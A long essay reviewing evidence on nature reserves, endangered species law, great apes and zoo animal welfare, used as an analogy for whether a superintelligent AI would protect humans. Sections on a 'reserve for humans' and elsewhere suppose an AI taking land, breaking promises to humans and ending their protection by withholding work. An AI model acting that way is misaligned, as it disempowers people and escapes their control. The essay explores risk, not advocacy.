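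### Money, staff and management

Poorer countries have a more basic problem, a shortage of money. Down To Earth's *Protected areas expanding fast but failing to halt nature loss, studies warn* reports an estimate that low- and middle-income countries would need $13.7 billion a year to manage their reserves if they met the 30% target. International funding for such reserves was just over $1.1 billion in 2024. Much of it goes to short projects, though reserves need rangers every year, and a large share pays for new reserves instead of running existing ones. At Yerevan, governments and donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding for biodiversity work of all kinds, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Even if all of it went to managing reserves, it would cover less than two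 months of the estimated annual cost.

The evidence that reserves with more staff and better management do better is weaker than one might expect. Geldmann and colleagues had management scores for 407 of their reserves and found no link between the scores and changes in pressure. They blame problems with the scores, which is plausible, since other studies have found that money and staff matter.

The waterbird study gives firmer support. It drew on 1,506 reserves and on counts of 27,055 populations in 68 countries, each population being one species at one site. In the main analysis of about 7,300 populations, protection helped 27%, harmed 21% and made no detectable difference to 48%. The statistical model failed for the rest. Most of the populations in the 48% were stable or growing anyway, so they hardly count as failures. Some of the harm may have been a side effect of good management, for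 example if managers kept the water at a level that suits rare waders but not common ducks.

Wauchope and colleagues found that reserves designated for waterbirds or their habitat were more likely than other reserves to benefit these birds. A large reserve with this designation was about 9 percentage points more likely to benefit a population than a small one without it, although the estimates ranged from 1 to 25. The researchers had no worldwide record of what anyone did at each site, so they used the legal designation as their measure of management. Presumably some designated reserves are barely managed and some others are managed carefully for birds, so the true effect of management is probably larger. The study also couldn't include wetlands that developers had drained completely, because people stop counting birds at a site that has none. Its estimates therefore leave out any benefit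 from preventing complete drainage, the worst outcome.

Finland has unusually good records for species that most studies ignore. Santangeli, Weigel and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed effects of a national protected area network*, compared matched sites inside and outside reserves over four decades for 638 species, from elk to microscopic algae. Most species fared the same in both. Protection helped 19% of bird species and seemed to harm 12%; it helped 3% of plant species and seemed to harm 5%. The species that benefited mostly declined more slowly and rarely recovered. When Santangeli and colleagues counted only the years after a site gained protection, the share of bird species that benefited rose to a quarter, and no harm was detectable. For mammals, plants and algae, larger reserves did better than small ones. Restricting the analysis to reserves in the strictest legal category made no clear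 difference.

### Fishing inside marine reserves

Two papers published in *Science* on the same day in July 2025 seem to contradict each other about marine reserves. Both used satellite radar, which can detect a fishing vessel even if the transponder that broadcasts its position is off.

*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal marine reserves between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking systems had missed two thirds of the detected vessels. In the strictest reserves, where nothing is supposed to be taken, they had missed 80%, perhaps because captains there had more reason to hide.

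Jennifer Raynor and colleagues studied 1,380 reserves that ban industrial fishing and together cover 2.1% of the ocean. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that these reserves had about nine times fewer fishing vessels per square kilometre than unprotected coastal waters. In the 455 reserves that satellites imaged most often, radar detected an average of one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, an area nearly the size of Slovenia. Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* reports that only seven reserves had vessels on more than half of the days observed.

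The papers disagree mostly because they studied different reserves. Seguin and colleagues examined 6,021 reserves of every kind, including many where industrial fishing is legal, and sorted them by the IUCN's management categories, which describe a reserve's aims. Raynor's team used a classification based on what the regulations forbid and how managers apply them. A reserve can have strict aims and loose rules, so the ban seems to matter more than the category. More than 80% of the EU's marine reserves have only weak restrictions, according to Down To Earth. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (2025) reports that France says it protects over 33% of its waters, but effective rules cover only 4%.

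The evidence doesn't quite show that strict bans make marine reserves work. Sara Orofino, one of Raynor's co-authors, said further research would have to show whether the bans keep vessels out or whether governments put them where no vessels went anyway. Seguin's team favours the second explanation. They found that a reserve's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its category did, and they think governments often choose little-used waters to meet their targets easily. Neither study compared the same waters before and after a ban. Bans probably keep some vessels out, since the fish that build up in the reserves are worth poaching, but the ninefold difference may exaggerate their effect.

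### Where protection has worked

The favourable evidence is strongest for forests. Papunen and colleagues reviewed 275 analyses that used satellite or aerial data and tried to estimate what would have happened without protection. Most found a positive overall effect, though often a small or uneven one. The review cites one worldwide estimate that about 71% of reserves prevent some forest loss and that together they avoid about 30% of it, and another that reserves reduce habitat loss in general by 33%. Tropical reserves also reduce forest fires, most of all where human pressure is high, which is where a reserve can achieve the most according to the product above.

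Avoiding 30% of the loss across an area that size is a real achievement, but it is far from what most people imagine when they hear that a forest is protected. If reserves everywhere did equally well, they would avoid about as much loss on the 17% of land they cover as perfect protection would on 5%. The evidence is also skewed towards forests, with 69% of the analyses covering only forests and 3% covering only other habitats, where Geldmann and colleagues got their worst results.

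Counting animals can show whether they survive in the habitat that is left. *Protected areas slow declines unevenly across the tetrapod tree of life* (Nowakowski et al., 2023) analysed 2,239 populations of land vertebrates. Populations inside reserves shrank by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.8% at similar unprotected sites. At those rates, a population of 1,000 animals would fall in twenty years to about 920 inside a reserve and 700 outside. Birds and amphibians benefited most, and reserves did more good in countries with effective governments.

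That looks much better than the result for human pressure, but both results can be right. Animals may benefit from a ban on hunting, and the pressure index doesn't measure hunting. Scientists are also more likely to count animals in reserves that have staff, a field station and a road, so the populations with good data may come disproportionately from reserves that are protected in practice.

The most optimistic study, *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer and colleagues, 2024), covers conservation of every kind, including creating and managing reserves, removing invasive species and restoring habitat. It combined 186 studies containing 665 trials, each of which compared results with and without a conservation action. In about two thirds of the trials, the action improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. Some of the failures also brought benefits, as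 when seahorses became scarcer in some marine reserves because protection had helped the octopuses that eat them.

Successful trials may be more likely to be published, which would raise the figure. But the larger difference from the studies of reserves is that most of these trials tested direct work, such as killing rats or replanting a marsh, whereas a global survey of reserves includes thousands where nobody did anything after signing the law. Smith and colleagues found the same contrast between direct work and laws alone among very rare birds and mammals.

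A reserve works only if there is a threat to stop, a rule that forbids it, and somebody with the means and the will to enforce the rule. Size and the support of people who live nearby also help, but the reserve's official category matters surprisingly little.

### A reserve for humans

An AI that set land aside for humans early on would have the same reason as a government to choose land it had no use for. Most people live on land that an expanding AI would probably want. It could move them somewhere less useful, or protect them where they are and exempt its own mines, cables and cooling water from the rules, much as European governments exempt trawlers.

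Some of the reasons reserves fail would matter less if a superintelligence were protecting humans. It wouldn't run out of rangers, and it could watch the whole boundary at once. If it were the only powerful AI, there would also be no poachers to keep out, because no one else could take the land. The reserve's survival would then depend on whether the AI kept its promise not to take the land, even when it wanted something inside. If there were several powerful AIs, humans would need their protector to defend the boundary against the others, and poor enforcement would be a danger again.

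A human reserve on land that no AI wanted would look like a complete success at first. People might live there undisturbed for decades. It would match the top row of the table of made-up reserves, where nearly everything survives but the strict rules prevent almost no loss. The remote reserves in the study by Geldmann and colleagues were also quiet in 1995, before the farms arrived. Many governments have gone further and shrunk or abolished reserves once they wanted the land.

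The people inside would find it hard to measure how well they were protected. Unless the AI had chosen not to protect a matched group of humans, they would have no one to compare themselves with. Nor could they compare the present with an earlier period in which the AI had wanted their land and taken it. The most useful evidence would come from places that held something the AI needed. If the AI was short of copper but left a large deposit under a town untouched, that would be better evidence of protection than fifty undisturbed years in a desert it had no use for.

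## Legal protection: extinctions prevented, partial recovery and withdrawal

Governments protect species by law as well as by setting land aside. They ban killing or trading certain animals, block projects that would wipe out a species, and pay staff to look after the survivors. Judged by whether species still exist, legal protection has a much better record than reserves. Recovery is far less common than survival, and governments can withdraw protection when it becomes inconvenient.

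### Extinctions prevented

In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) estimated that conservation of all kinds saved 28 to 48 bird and mammal species from extinction between 1993 and 2020. Fifteen others died out or very probably did. Without conservation, about three to four times as many species would have died out.

Because nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, Bolam and colleagues relied on expert estimates. They picked 60 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 250 adults, still faced threats and had received conservation help. Working alone, 28 experts on birds and 26 on mammals estimated the probability that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had ended in 1993. They then saw how far they agreed, discussed each species on conference calls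 and revised their estimates anonymously. This method, called a Delphi exercise, lets experts share what they know while making it harder for a few confident people to sway the rest.

The low total of 28 counts only species with a median estimate of at least 90%, and the high total counts every species above 50%. Both include nine species that survived only in captivity at some point in the period. Adding up the probabilities, so that a species with a 70% chance of extinction counts as 0.7 of an extinction, gives about 49. The high total is therefore closer to the experts' estimates.

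These opinions come from people who co-wrote the paper and mostly work in conservation, so they may have overrated their own field. But the exercise gave conservation no credit for species outside its short list, or for any reptiles, fish or plants. The comparison by Smith and colleagues of very rare species with and without direct help also supports these opinions.

The best-known law of this kind is the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. It bans killing or harming animals on an official list and forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to wipe out a listed species. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) reviewed 1,747 species, subspecies and local populations that were currently or formerly listed. They found 97 that were extinct or possibly extinct, but 71 of those were last seen before they were listed, so the Act never had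 a chance to save them. That leaves 26 losses, only four of them confirmed, among nearly 1,700 species.

To estimate how many would have died out without the Act, they used a formula:

expected extinctions = number of species × 67% × 25/100

Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the US Endangered Species Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They started from an older estimate that an endangered species has a 67% chance of dying out within a century. They scaled that down to 25 years, the average time species had spent on the list, and applied it to about 1,740 species.

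The estimate of 291 prevented extinctions depends almost entirely on the 67% figure. That figure may be too high, because a population of a thousand can shrink for a long time before its last member dies. But it would have to be far too high for the Act to have prevented no extinctions. The 26 losses would then imply a risk of 6% per century, which is hard to believe for species this rare. All four authors work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the Act and sues to enforce it, so the figure of 291 deserves some caution. It is much safer to say that the Act has prevented many extinctions.

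### Why few species recover

Officials declared only 54 species fully recovered in the Act's first 48 years, according to *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022). E&E News' *Most listed plants and animals are declining* reports that about a third of 1,292 listed species were stable and 8% were improving, while most of the rest were declining, based on official reports filed between 1990 and 2010.

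One reason is that protection comes late. Among species listed between 1985 and 1991, the median vertebrate had 1,075 individuals left and the median plant fewer than 120. Eberhard and colleagues found no significant change in those numbers for species listed from 1992 to 2020. The law gives officials two years to decide on a petition, but the median wait was 9.1 years for species petitioned for in the 2000s. The median wait fell to 3 years in the following decade, when far fewer petitions came in. Greenwald and colleagues counted 47 species that had died out while waiting for a decision.

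Funding per species has also fallen by nearly half since 1985, while the list has more than quadrupled. Eberhard and colleagues saw no clear link to which party was in power. In *How many species in the United States warrant consideration*, Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) put the number of protected species at 1,682 and found another 2,204 with threats well enough documented that they may need protection.

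Defenders of the Act reply that it is too early to judge. Researchers found that listed birds had been protected for an average of 36 years, while their official recovery plans expected recovery to take 63. This is a fair response to the charge that the Act has failed because only a few percent of species have left the list, but it doesn't explain why so many were still declining.

Marine animals have done better. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* found that these animals were recovering. Many had declined mainly because people hunted them or caught them in nets, which a law can stop fairly directly, and nobody had turned their habitat into farmland. On land, a ban on killing is rarely enough. According to *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, conservation accounts for 71% of the cases in which a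 bird or mammal moved to a safer Red List category. For birds, though, experts credited laws and trade controls less often than expected given how widely countries use them, and were more likely to credit practical work such as moving birds to new sites or controlling invasive species.

The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless bird from an Australian island, shows that a species can be safe from extinction for decades without fully recovering. About 23 were left in the late 1970s. Conservationists removed the island's wild pigs and cats and released captive-bred birds, and the population rose to around 200, where it stayed for four decades. In 2019 they also removed the rats and mice, and by 2024 there were 1,638 woodhens.

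All of the mammals and 91% of the birds that Bolam and colleagues counted as saved from extinction are still Endangered, Critically Endangered or Extinct in the Wild. They counted the vaquita porpoise as saved, although only six known individuals remained in 2018.

The worldwide figures look similar. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes an analysis of land vertebrates whose Red List category changed between 1980 and 2008. Of 928 changes, 860 were for the worse. Conservation was responsible for 64 of the 68 improvements, and without it the overall decline would have been at least a fifth faster. Slowing the decline by that much is an achievement, but the animals' extinction risk still rose overall.

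### Conservation-reliant species

Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) reviewed the official recovery plans for species listed under the Endangered Species Act and concluded that 84% of them are conservation-reliant, which means that they would decline again if active management stopped, even after reaching their recovery goals. The Act was based on the assumption that a species would no longer need management once it had recovered.

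Kirtland's warbler, a songbird that breeds mainly in Michigan, came off the US endangered species list in 2019 but still depends on foresters. It nests only among young jack pines. Wildfires used to clear the old trees and let young ones grow, but people now put the fires out, so foresters cut and replant thousands of acres on a schedule.

A species like this depends on its protector staying interested for as long as it exists. Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year that the protector gives up. The chance that help continues for t years is then

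P(still protected after t years) = 0.99^t

which is about 60% after 50 years, 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. The 1% is invented, but any constant risk has the same effect in the end. Goble, Wiens and colleagues (2012), in *Conservation-Reliant Species*, doubted that society would be willing to keep up so much work.

Some recovered species need hardly any further help. Smith and colleagues mention the Seychelles kestrel and two small birds on the island of Rodrigues. But ending the harm is often not enough for a species that has become very rare. Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025), in *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, modelled what would happen if humans immediately removed every threat across at least half the range of each of about 10,000 bird species. That would prevent only half the expected extinctions. Many of the other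 species would need their own recovery programmes.

Humans are not in that position today, since they feed themselves and raise their own children. But if an AI ran the farms, power grids and hospitals for a few generations, people might lose the skills to run them, and the AI could then end their protection just by stopping work.

### The great apes

Musk pointed to protected zones for chimpanzees as evidence that a stronger species can restrain itself. Humans have been trying to make such zones work for apes since at least 1925, when the Belgian colonial government created Africa's first national park, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, largely to protect its gorillas.

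| Ape | Red List category | Approximate number | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | Endangered | 1,063 | Rising |
| Grauer's gorilla | Critically Endangered | 6,800 | Falling |
| Cross River gorilla | Critically Endangered | Under 300 | Uncertain |
| Western lowland gorilla | Critically Endangered | 316,000 | Falling |
| Chimpanzee, all subspecies | Endangered | A few hundred thousand | Falling |
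| Western chimpanzee | Critically Endangered | 53,000 | Falling |

The mountain gorilla is a conservation success. In 1981 only about 250 lived on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. Surveys finished in 2016 and 2018 found 604 there and 459 in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda. In 2018 the IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from Critically Endangered to Endangered.

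In *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas*, Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared gorillas that staff followed daily with those they did not. All of the Virunga gorillas lived in national parks with anti-poaching patrols, but some groups were also used to people, so staff could follow them through each day and vets could free them from snares or treat them for pneumonia. Between 1967 and 2008, the closely followed gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7%. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become about 330 in thirty years with daily attention and about 80 without it. Robbins and colleagues attributed up to 40% of the difference to veterinary care and most of the rest to better protection from poachers.

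The patrols seem to have prevented a collapse, and the population grew because of people who knew each animal and watched it every day. This precedent weakens the hope that an AI would protect humans and otherwise leave them alone.

It is also hard to copy, because mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest totalling roughly 800 square kilometres and tourists pay a great deal to see them. *Guns, germs, and trees* (Strindberg et al., 2018) estimated that there were about 362,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013, that their numbers were falling by 2.7% a year, and that around 80% of the region's gorillas and chimpanzees lived outside protected areas. Hunting and Ebola were major causes of the decline. At that rate, the western lowland gorilla population fell by some 46,000 in five years, more than forty times the number of mountain gorillas in the world.

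So Musk is right that humans have chosen not to exterminate the apes, and every kind of great ape alive a century ago still exists. But most of the apes his argument relies on live outside the zones he mentioned, and their numbers are falling. The one population that is clearly growing is small enough for people to guard the apes almost individually.

### Shrinking a reserve

A government can shrink a reserve, weaken its rules or abolish it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) records 3,749 such decisions in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection, an area slightly larger than Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. In 62% of cases the reason was related to industrial projects such as mines, oil fields and dams.

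The area removed is small, equal to about 2% of the land that governments now protect, and most reserves have kept their boundaries. However, 78% of the decisions came after 2000. There were many more reserves to shrink by then, and better records, but the timing also fits the idea that governments give up reserves when they find another use for the land. Around 1970, Rwanda turned over a large part of its gorilla park to farms growing pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. Gorilla tourism has since become a major source of income, and Rwanda now plans to expand the park.

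### Losing protection by recovering

Recovery can also lead to weaker protection for a species. Strict legal protection helped wolves return to much of Europe, and the number in the European Union rose from about 11,000 in 2012 to about 20,000 in 2023. Wolves kill around 65,000 farm animals a year in the EU, mostly sheep and goats; the EU has around 60 million sheep. In 2025 the EU lowered the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected", which makes it easier for member states to allow hunting as long as they keep the wolf population in good condition.

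Withdrawing protection from a recovered species fits the purpose of protection laws, which is to get species out of danger, and it lets officials concentrate on those that still need help. But if a law protects a species only while it is rare, people may start killing it again once its numbers pass some threshold, and the population can settle not far above the point where protection would return. That threshold may be low. For more than a third of the American species with recovery plans, the target number of separate populations is no higher than the number that existed when the species was listed.

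### The American definition of harm

The present United States government has changed the meaning of the Endangered Species Act without changing its text. The Act forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, and it defines "take" to include harming one. Simpson's *Feds Repeal Regulatory Definition of “Harm” Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) explains that, from 1975, official regulations counted some damage to habitat as harm. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Summary of the Final Rule Rescinding the Definition of ‘Harm’* (2026) quotes the old wording, which covered "significant habitat modification or degradation where it actually kills or injures wildlife".

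The government deleted that definition in July 2026, effective 14 September. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, compares spearing the last few fish of a species with filling in their pond. The species dies out either way, but under the new reading only the spearing clearly breaks this part of the law.

The Department of the Interior (2026) defends the change as a return to what the Act says after years of federal overreach. It relies on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts must no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A practical argument for the change is that punishing people for having a rare animal on their land can give them a reason to get rid of its habitat first. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina cut their pines early when they had endangered woodpeckers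 nearby, presumably so that the birds would never move in. Their finding is a good argument for paying landowners to keep the trees, but a weaker one for letting them cut the trees down after the birds have arrived.

Much of the Act is still in force. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying habitat that officials have marked as critical for a listed species (Jones, *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection*, 2026). The rule change drew three lawsuits within days (National Law Review, *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four further proposals that would give economic concerns more weight. In September the administration moved to allow accidental injuries and deaths of listed animals (Common Dreams, *Conservationists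 Call Trump's Latest Endangered Species Policy 'All-Out War on America's Wildlife'*, 2026).

### The exemption for Gulf oil

Since 1978, the Act has also let a committee of senior officials, known as the God Squad, exempt a project even if it may wipe out a species. The committee normally has to weigh the project against its alternatives, but it must grant the exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires one.

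On 31 March 2026 the committee used this clause to exempt all oil and gas activity in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) calls it the broadest exemption in the law's history. Rice's whale lives in the Gulf, and government biologists think only about 50 are left (OPB, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the committee about Iran's efforts to block the Strait of Hormuz, the world's busiest oil route.

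The drilling companies still face limits, because the exempted activities include the existing measures to avoid or reduce harm, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* points out. Hegseth's finding was mostly about lawsuits. A complaint against the exemption, published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, argues that he gave no evidence of a conflict between drilling and protecting species, only of a risk that a court might one day stop the drilling.

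So the whales' main loss may be that people can no longer go to court for them. Farah (2026) reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* that in June a judge dismissed an earlier case about the government's analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had made the case pointless.

### Why some protections hold

Governments are better at preventing extinction than at restoring a species' numbers, largely because restoration demands more. The last fifty birds of a species may need only one patch of forest and a few devoted people, but returning the species to its old range could mean taking land from thousands of farmers. Extinction is also a single event that people can blame on somebody, whereas ministers rarely face consequences for a population's slow decline from 300,000 to 200,000.

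How much people must give up for protection also helps explain when it ends, since the wolf, the Gulf whales and many of the shrunken reserves all stood in the way of something people wanted. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some protections have survived for decades even though people gave up a lot for them.

The definition of harm under the Endangered Species Act restricted what people could do on their own land for 51 years, under presidents of both parties. The Supreme Court upheld it in a case about the old forests of the northern spotted owl, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026). Logging in the federal forests where the owl lives fell by more than 80% from its 1980s level, largely because of court rulings and the plan that followed them. But the owl kept declining, mostly because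 a larger owl from the east moved into its forests. The protection stayed in place even though it badly hurt people in the timber towns and didn't work very well.

A large part of the reason is that outsiders can enforce the law. Private citizens can sue anyone who harms a listed animal, including a government body, and offenders can go to prison, as the National Law Review explains. A president who disliked the rule could not end it by telling officials not to enforce it. Repealing it took a formal public process, and opponents of repeal could challenge the result.

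The case of the snail darter, a small fish in Tennessee, shows both the strength and the limits of such a law. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam because it would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. Congress responded by creating a committee known as the God Squad, which met in 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt the dam. It concluded that the dam wasn't worth finishing, even though most of the money had already been spent. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway, in a few lines of a spending bill. Neither the Court nor the committee could stop Congress from making an exception to its own law. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and people later found more elsewhere.

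Mountain gorillas kept their protection through the Rwandan genocide and decades of war in eastern Congo, with little help from courts. It lasted because rangers stayed at their posts and foreign donors and governments kept paying for it, partly because living gorillas bring in money. Armed groups and poachers have killed more than 200 Virunga National Park rangers. In 2017 Rwanda raised the price of an hour with a gorilla family to $1,500.

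The international ban on commercial whaling has lasted since 1986, but it is weaker evidence because most countries gave up little by agreeing to it. Cheaper substitutes had replaced whale oil long before. Japan, which still wanted the meat, left the agreement in 2019.

In all of these cases, humans defended the animals against other humans. A timber company that ignored the owl had to deal with judges and campaigners at least as powerful as its directors. Humans living under a single superintelligence would have no defenders as powerful as the AI, and no court that it had to obey. If there were several AIs of similar strength, some might hold the others to an agreement about humans, provided they valued the agreement more than a share of what they could take by breaking it.

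## Health and behaviour of animals kept in captivity

A zoo does far more for each of its animals than a reserve or a law can. It feeds them, treats their illnesses and keeps predators away, and it usually wants them to live. Zoo animals are therefore the best evidence on how well a population lives when its protector wants it alive and pays for its keep. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth et al., 2026) states that most zoo animals are now likely to outlive their wild relatives. But in some species that live longer in zoos, animals still spend hours a day walking the same loop.

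### Measuring an animal's welfare

Captive animals can't report how they feel, so researchers infer their welfare from physical and behavioural signs. They record how long animals live and how many infants die, partly because a stressed mother is more likely to lose her young. They also measure stress hormones, often from dung, and watch for stereotypies, which are repeated movements with no apparent function, such as pacing.

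All of these signs are ambiguous. Mason and Veasey (2010), in *What Do Population-Level Welfare Indices Suggest About the Well-Being of Zoo Elephants?*, note that most such measures are also affected by things unrelated to well-being. A virus can kill young elephants in a good zoo, for example. Hormone levels are no easier to interpret. *Investigating the adaptive coping mechanisms of rewilded elephants* reports that adult elephants released from captivity had higher levels of stress hormones than adults that had never been captive. But males held captive for 15 to 17 years had higher levels than males held for 24 to 27, which one would not expect if the harm simply built up.

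*Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?* attributes stereotypies mainly to frustration or brain dysfunction, though habit may play a part and the movements may help some animals cope. It estimates that such behaviour affects at least 10,000 captive wild animals. Counts of affected animals can mislead because they don't show how much time each animal spends on the behaviour. *Predictors of psychological stress and behavioural diversity among captive red panda* found stereotypies in 24 of 26 red pandas in Indian zoos, but the behaviour took up only 2% of the pandas' time.

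### Why polar bears pace

In 2003 the animal-welfare researchers Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason studied why some carnivores do much worse in zoos than others. They compared 35 species, using more than 1,000 scientific articles and data from more than 500 zoos, according to the Associated Press (2003). They tested whether pacing and infant deaths were linked to defending territory, depending on hunting or roaming over large areas in the wild, and found a link only to roaming. Polar bears did worst. In enclosures about a millionth the size of their natural range, 65% of their infants died and adults spent 25% of their time pacing. Grizzly bears, Arctic foxes and American mink, which roam less, did better.

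This seemed to mean that polar bears need more room, but later work by Mason's own group suggests otherwise. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, used newer records of 456 pacing animals and 13,518 zoo births. The size of a species' range still predicted pacing, though weakly, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young. They then tested other features that tend to go with a large range. The best predictor was

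ratio = distance travelled in a day / circumference of the yearly range

where the range is treated as a circle. An animal that walks 3.5 kilometres a day and uses 100 square kilometres a year has a ratio of about 0.1. A low ratio means that the animal lives in one small part of its range for a while and then moves on. Wolves have a ratio of 0.08 and coyotes one of 0.86.

Species with low ratios paced more and lost more of their young. Without the polar bear, an extreme case, the ratio accounted for 44% of the differences between species in pacing and 16% of those in deaths of young. Once Bandeli and colleagues controlled for the ratio, range size made no clear difference to pacing. Body size and daily walking distance didn't explain the pattern either.

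Bandeli and colleagues suggest that a roaming animal is used to deciding when to leave, which way to go and where to settle. Its pacing may be a frustrated attempt to move on. If so, a bigger enclosure won't help much, and the animal needs more control over its life, more novelty or harder problems to solve. Nobody has established which of these works best. The result for pacing also rests on only 19 species.

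Deaths among the young still vary enormously, even though zoos protect them from hunger and predators:

| Species | Zoo-born young that die before age one | Estimate for the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | Under 26% | 39–76% |
| Polar bear | 52% | 45% |
| Grey seal | 63% | 40–60% |

Coping well with captivity can also put animals at risk, because owners have less reason to improve a bare cage if the animals breed reliably in it. Red foxes and American mink, which both have fairly high ratios, are the carnivores most often farmed for fur. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* says that mink probably adapt better than wider-ranging carnivores, but still lists cramped, simple cages as a hazard to them.

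### Elephants in zoos, Amboseli and Burma

Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, published the best-known comparison of captive and wild lifespans in 2008. They followed 786 females in European zoos and compared them with 1,089 elephants in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and 2,905 that worked in the Burmese timber industry. These are the median lifespans of females, leaving out stillbirths and premature births:

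| | Zoo-born | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years | 56.0 years in Amboseli, or 35.9 counting deaths caused by humans |
| Asian elephants | 18.9 years | 41.7 years for captive-born timber elephants |

The zoo figure for African elephants is uncertain because the data could not set an upper limit on it. The evidence for Asian elephants is stronger. In zoos, a female's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Zoo-born Asian elephants also died earlier in adulthood than wild-caught ones, which had typically arrived at about age three. Clubb and colleagues concluded that the damage happens before birth or in early infancy. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo lowered its chances of survival for the next four years.

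The timber elephants weren't free either. They work for people by day and find their own food in the forest at night, as *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* explains. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2020), in *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants*, studied 1,947 calves and found that the risk of death rose by more than 50% at the age of four, when handlers tame them. So zoos had done worse than the timber industry, even though they provided vets and regular meals.

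*The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* found that adult survival in zoos had improved significantly for both elephant species since 1910, and was better than in some populations outside zoos and worse than in others. In a study led and summarized by ZSL (2026), Fiona Sach and colleagues examined records of more than 3,000 zoo elephants and found that life expectancy had risen by up to 21% for females and 44% for males between the period from 1960 to 1992 and the years since. Zoo elephants' survival now matches or exceeds that of elephants in Amboseli, in another Kenyan population and in the timber camps.

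In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objects that the study counts deaths caused by humans in the Kenyan populations. Counting such deaths lowered the Amboseli median from 56 years to 36 in the 2008 paper. Including them shows whether a zoo is safer than an actual national park, while excluding them comes closer to showing whether a zoo is as good for an elephant as a park where people don't kill elephants. Lewis also reports that Asian elephant infants of both sexes and female African elephant infants still survived less often in zoos. He complains that the new life expectancies of 30 to 40 years fall far short of the greatest ages in the wild, but this objection is weaker because it compares an average with a maximum.

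Neither side is neutral, since ZSL runs zoos and Lewis works for Born Free, which campaigns to end elephant-keeping in Britain. But they agree that a long life is not enough. According to a 2021 report that Lewis quotes, about 74% of Britain's zoo elephants had foot problems and a third showed stereotypies (repetitive behaviours with no apparent purpose). The average zoo group had 2.7 adult females, while wild groups have 6 to 60 members.

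### Which mammals live longer in zoos

Elephants are unusual among mammals in gaining so little from zoo life. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species and found that 84%, including every carnivore, lived longer in zoos. It defined longevity as the age by which 90% of animals alive at age one had died. In most species, ageing also progressed more slowly in zoos and started no earlier.

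How much a species benefited from zoo life depended on its pace of life. Fast-living species breed quickly and die young, often to predators, and zoos remove that danger. Slow-living species have few young and already survive well in the wild, so they benefited less, and a few did worse in zoos. Adult death rates varied much less in zoos than in the wild, and had little relation to the rates in the wild.

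Suppose a zoo brings every species' yearly death rate to 5%. Ignoring ageing, an adult then has an average of 20 years left, which is one divided by the yearly rate. An animal with a 30% death rate in the wild would have about 3 years left there, so it gains a lot from captivity, while one with a 2% rate would have 50 years and is worse off.

Tidière and colleagues could use only generations of which nearly all members had died, so their data on long-lived animals mostly reflect older zoos. The disadvantage for slow-living species may have shrunk since then. Diet also matters among ruminants, where species that graze on grass do better in captivity than those that browse on leaves and twigs.

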